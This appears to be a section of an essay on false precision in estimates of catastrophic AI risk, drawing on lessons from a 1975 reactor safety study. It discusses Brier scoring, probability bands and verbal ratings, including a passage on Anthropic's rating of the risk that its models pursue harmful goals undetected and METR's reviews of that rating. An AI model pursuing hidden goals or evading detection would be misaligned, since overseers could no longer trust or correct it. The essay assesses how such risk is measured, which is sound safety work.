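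One reason is how forecasts are scored. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 60% will on average score 0.01 worse than one who says 70%. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 100 is wrong by a factor of ten but will on average score only 0.00008 worse than one who gives the true chance. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger tenfold with almost no effect on their ranking.

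Other scoring rules penalize this more heavily, but they all need enough questions. If a forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated events a 1 in 100 chance, an observer could reject that figure with 95% confidence only after about 300 of them in a row had failed to happen. Whether an AI catastrophe happens by 2050 is a single question. If none happens, that outcome will favor a forecast of 2% over one of 6% by a factor of only 1.04 (0.98 divided by 0.94).

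In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. So a good general forecasting record didn't guarantee the best forecast, even on a closely related subject where the answer was known after 18 months.

Some of the skill probably carries over. Forecasters who have learned to look for past rates, change their minds in small steps and notice overconfidence should avoid the worst mistakes on any subject. Researchers could also score them on smaller AI disasters, which may happen often enough to measure their accuracy. That would test the low-severity end of an exceedance curve, but the forecasters would still have to extend the curve to catastrophes by judgment.

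The case against numbers seems sound when the aim is to compare a catastrophe forecast with a fixed limit, as a reactor analyst compares cancer risk with a health objective. It is a weaker reason not to ask for forecasts at all, because a wide spread of answers is useful information for a government. The NRC made a similar distinction in 1979, when it kept using risk comparisons but stopped relying on the estimate of total risk.

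### Bands that span orders of magnitude

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that AI risks lack the records needed for exact probabilities, and assessors using their "PRA for AI" framework give probability bands instead. An assessor might put a scenario's probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They compare this with probability bounds analysis, which carries a lower and an upper limit through a calculation.

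Using probability bands fixes the most obvious fault, which is implying more precision than the evidence supports. A band such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" doesn't imply a second significant digit, and two assessors who would have argued over 0.3% and 0.5% can agree on it. Readers of the 1975 study often couldn't tell measurements from opinions, which was one of the main complaints about it. The framework addresses this by requiring assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

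But an assessor who uses a band that covers a factor of ten still claims to know the answer within a factor of ten. For the control rods, the two ways of averaging gave results almost three bands apart, and the bounds were six bands apart. Suppose an AI scenario has four steps, and an assessor can say only that each has a probability between 5% and 50%. The product could be anywhere from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 16. That full range may be too wide, since all four steps are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless their errors are related, but a single band is too narrow.

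Bands can also separate similar probabilities and group very different ones. With a boundary at 1 in 100, probabilities of 0.9% and 1.1% fall in different bands even though they are practically the same, while 1.1% and 9% fall in the same band.

The workbook creates more problems when it combines the scenarios into one report card. A scenario might have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and a severity of "severe", which in the framework starts at 700 deaths and runs up to the next level at 40,000. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.7 and 400, a range that covers a factor of almost 600. The two bands show this uncertainty, but the workbook turns them into a single risk level from 0 to 9. Readers will naturally take a 6 to be clearly worse than a 5, although the two ranges of expected deaths may overlap.

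Using the highest level in each group biases scores upward. Suppose a group has ten scenarios that all belong at level 4, and assessors have a 10% chance of rating each one a level too high. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one scenario gets a 5, which gives the whole group a 5. A longer, more careful assessment would therefore tend to produce a higher score even if the AI system were no more dangerous.

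The framework also combines very different kinds of evidence, including benchmark results, attempts by testers to make the system misbehave, and theoretical arguments. A level based on repeated tests looks the same on the card as one based on an afternoon's discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues intend decision makers to read the card together with the documents that explain each rating, but they may read only the card, just as most people read only the executive summary of the NRC's long 1975 report. Showing the lowest and highest plausible level for each group would take little more space and make the card much harder to misread.

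### When the rating is a word

Some AI companies rate their risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the possibility that its models pursue harmful goals of their own in high-stakes settings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm "very low" in February and later raised the rating to "low". Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

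The steps of the argument are also expressed in words. Anthropic concludes that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", each on different grounds. It later claims that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

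Readers can't easily check how these words lead to "low". Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and another takes it to mean 1 in 10, and both take "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance of preventing the harm. The chance of having such a model and failing to prevent the harm is then 0.4% for the first reader and 4% for the second. Both could accept the argument and its conclusion even though their estimates differ tenfold. The word "low" avoids false numerical precision, but it can still give an impression of agreement that the evidence doesn't support.

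In May, the evaluation group METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for a different danger, AI automating research and development. In October, METR reviewed the newer misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

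A reactor study would express the reviewers' judgment as a central estimate with a very wide upper range. The rating "low" conveys only the central estimate, so the reviewers had to describe the range in sentences that most people who hear the rating won't read. Their evidence was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions, and their conclusions didn't change while the company was checking the text.

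METR had much more access to non-public information for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was "low", but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two organizations may have disagreed about the threshold and not about the word "low", probably because the threshold is more specific.

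An upper bound might have improved either rating. "Probably below 1%, but we can't rule out 10%" is no more exact than "low", but a regulator could compare it with a limit. A percentage such as 0.7% would not have helped, since the evidence doesn't support that much precision.

### Signs of false precision

Readers can look for many of the faults that Lewis and colleagues found in the 1975 study, most of which don't require any knowledge of reactors:

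- The estimate is far below anything that experience could show. If a company puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100,000 after using a model for six months, practically the whole figure comes from assumptions.

- A single number stands between bounds that are very far apart. Recalculating it with a different average or a different curve shows whether the evidence or the formula determined the answer.

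- The final range is narrower than the range of an important input. Unless the analyst can explain which errors cancel out, some of the uncertainty has probably gone missing on the way.

- The analyst studied a few cases and applied the result to many, with the same range.

- Readers can't tell which inputs are measurements, which come from a model and which are opinions, or whether the main result is a mean or a median. Some readers of the 1975 study took its medians for means and thought it predicted fewer failures than it did.

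- The summary is more confident than the chapters behind it, or compares the risk with a familiar hazard without saying how uncertain the comparison is.

Extra digits are the easiest sign of excess precision to spot, but they aren't always a fault. Cooper and colleagues gave the cancer risk in their earthquake example to three digits, as 5.55E-11 per year, although they call the work a proof of concept. Those digits let a reader check the calculation. SaferAI's estimate of $102 million a year for ransomware also has three digits, but it assumes 10 criminal groups, and an eleventh would add about $10 million. Both figures are fine in a worked calculation but would be misleading in a headline.

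False precision is harder to notice when it comes from a narrow interval around an average opinion. In the Delphi study of AI risks, the interval of 17% to 26% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities describes only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Asking four times as many experts would roughly halve the interval's width, even if none of them had learned anything new about AI.
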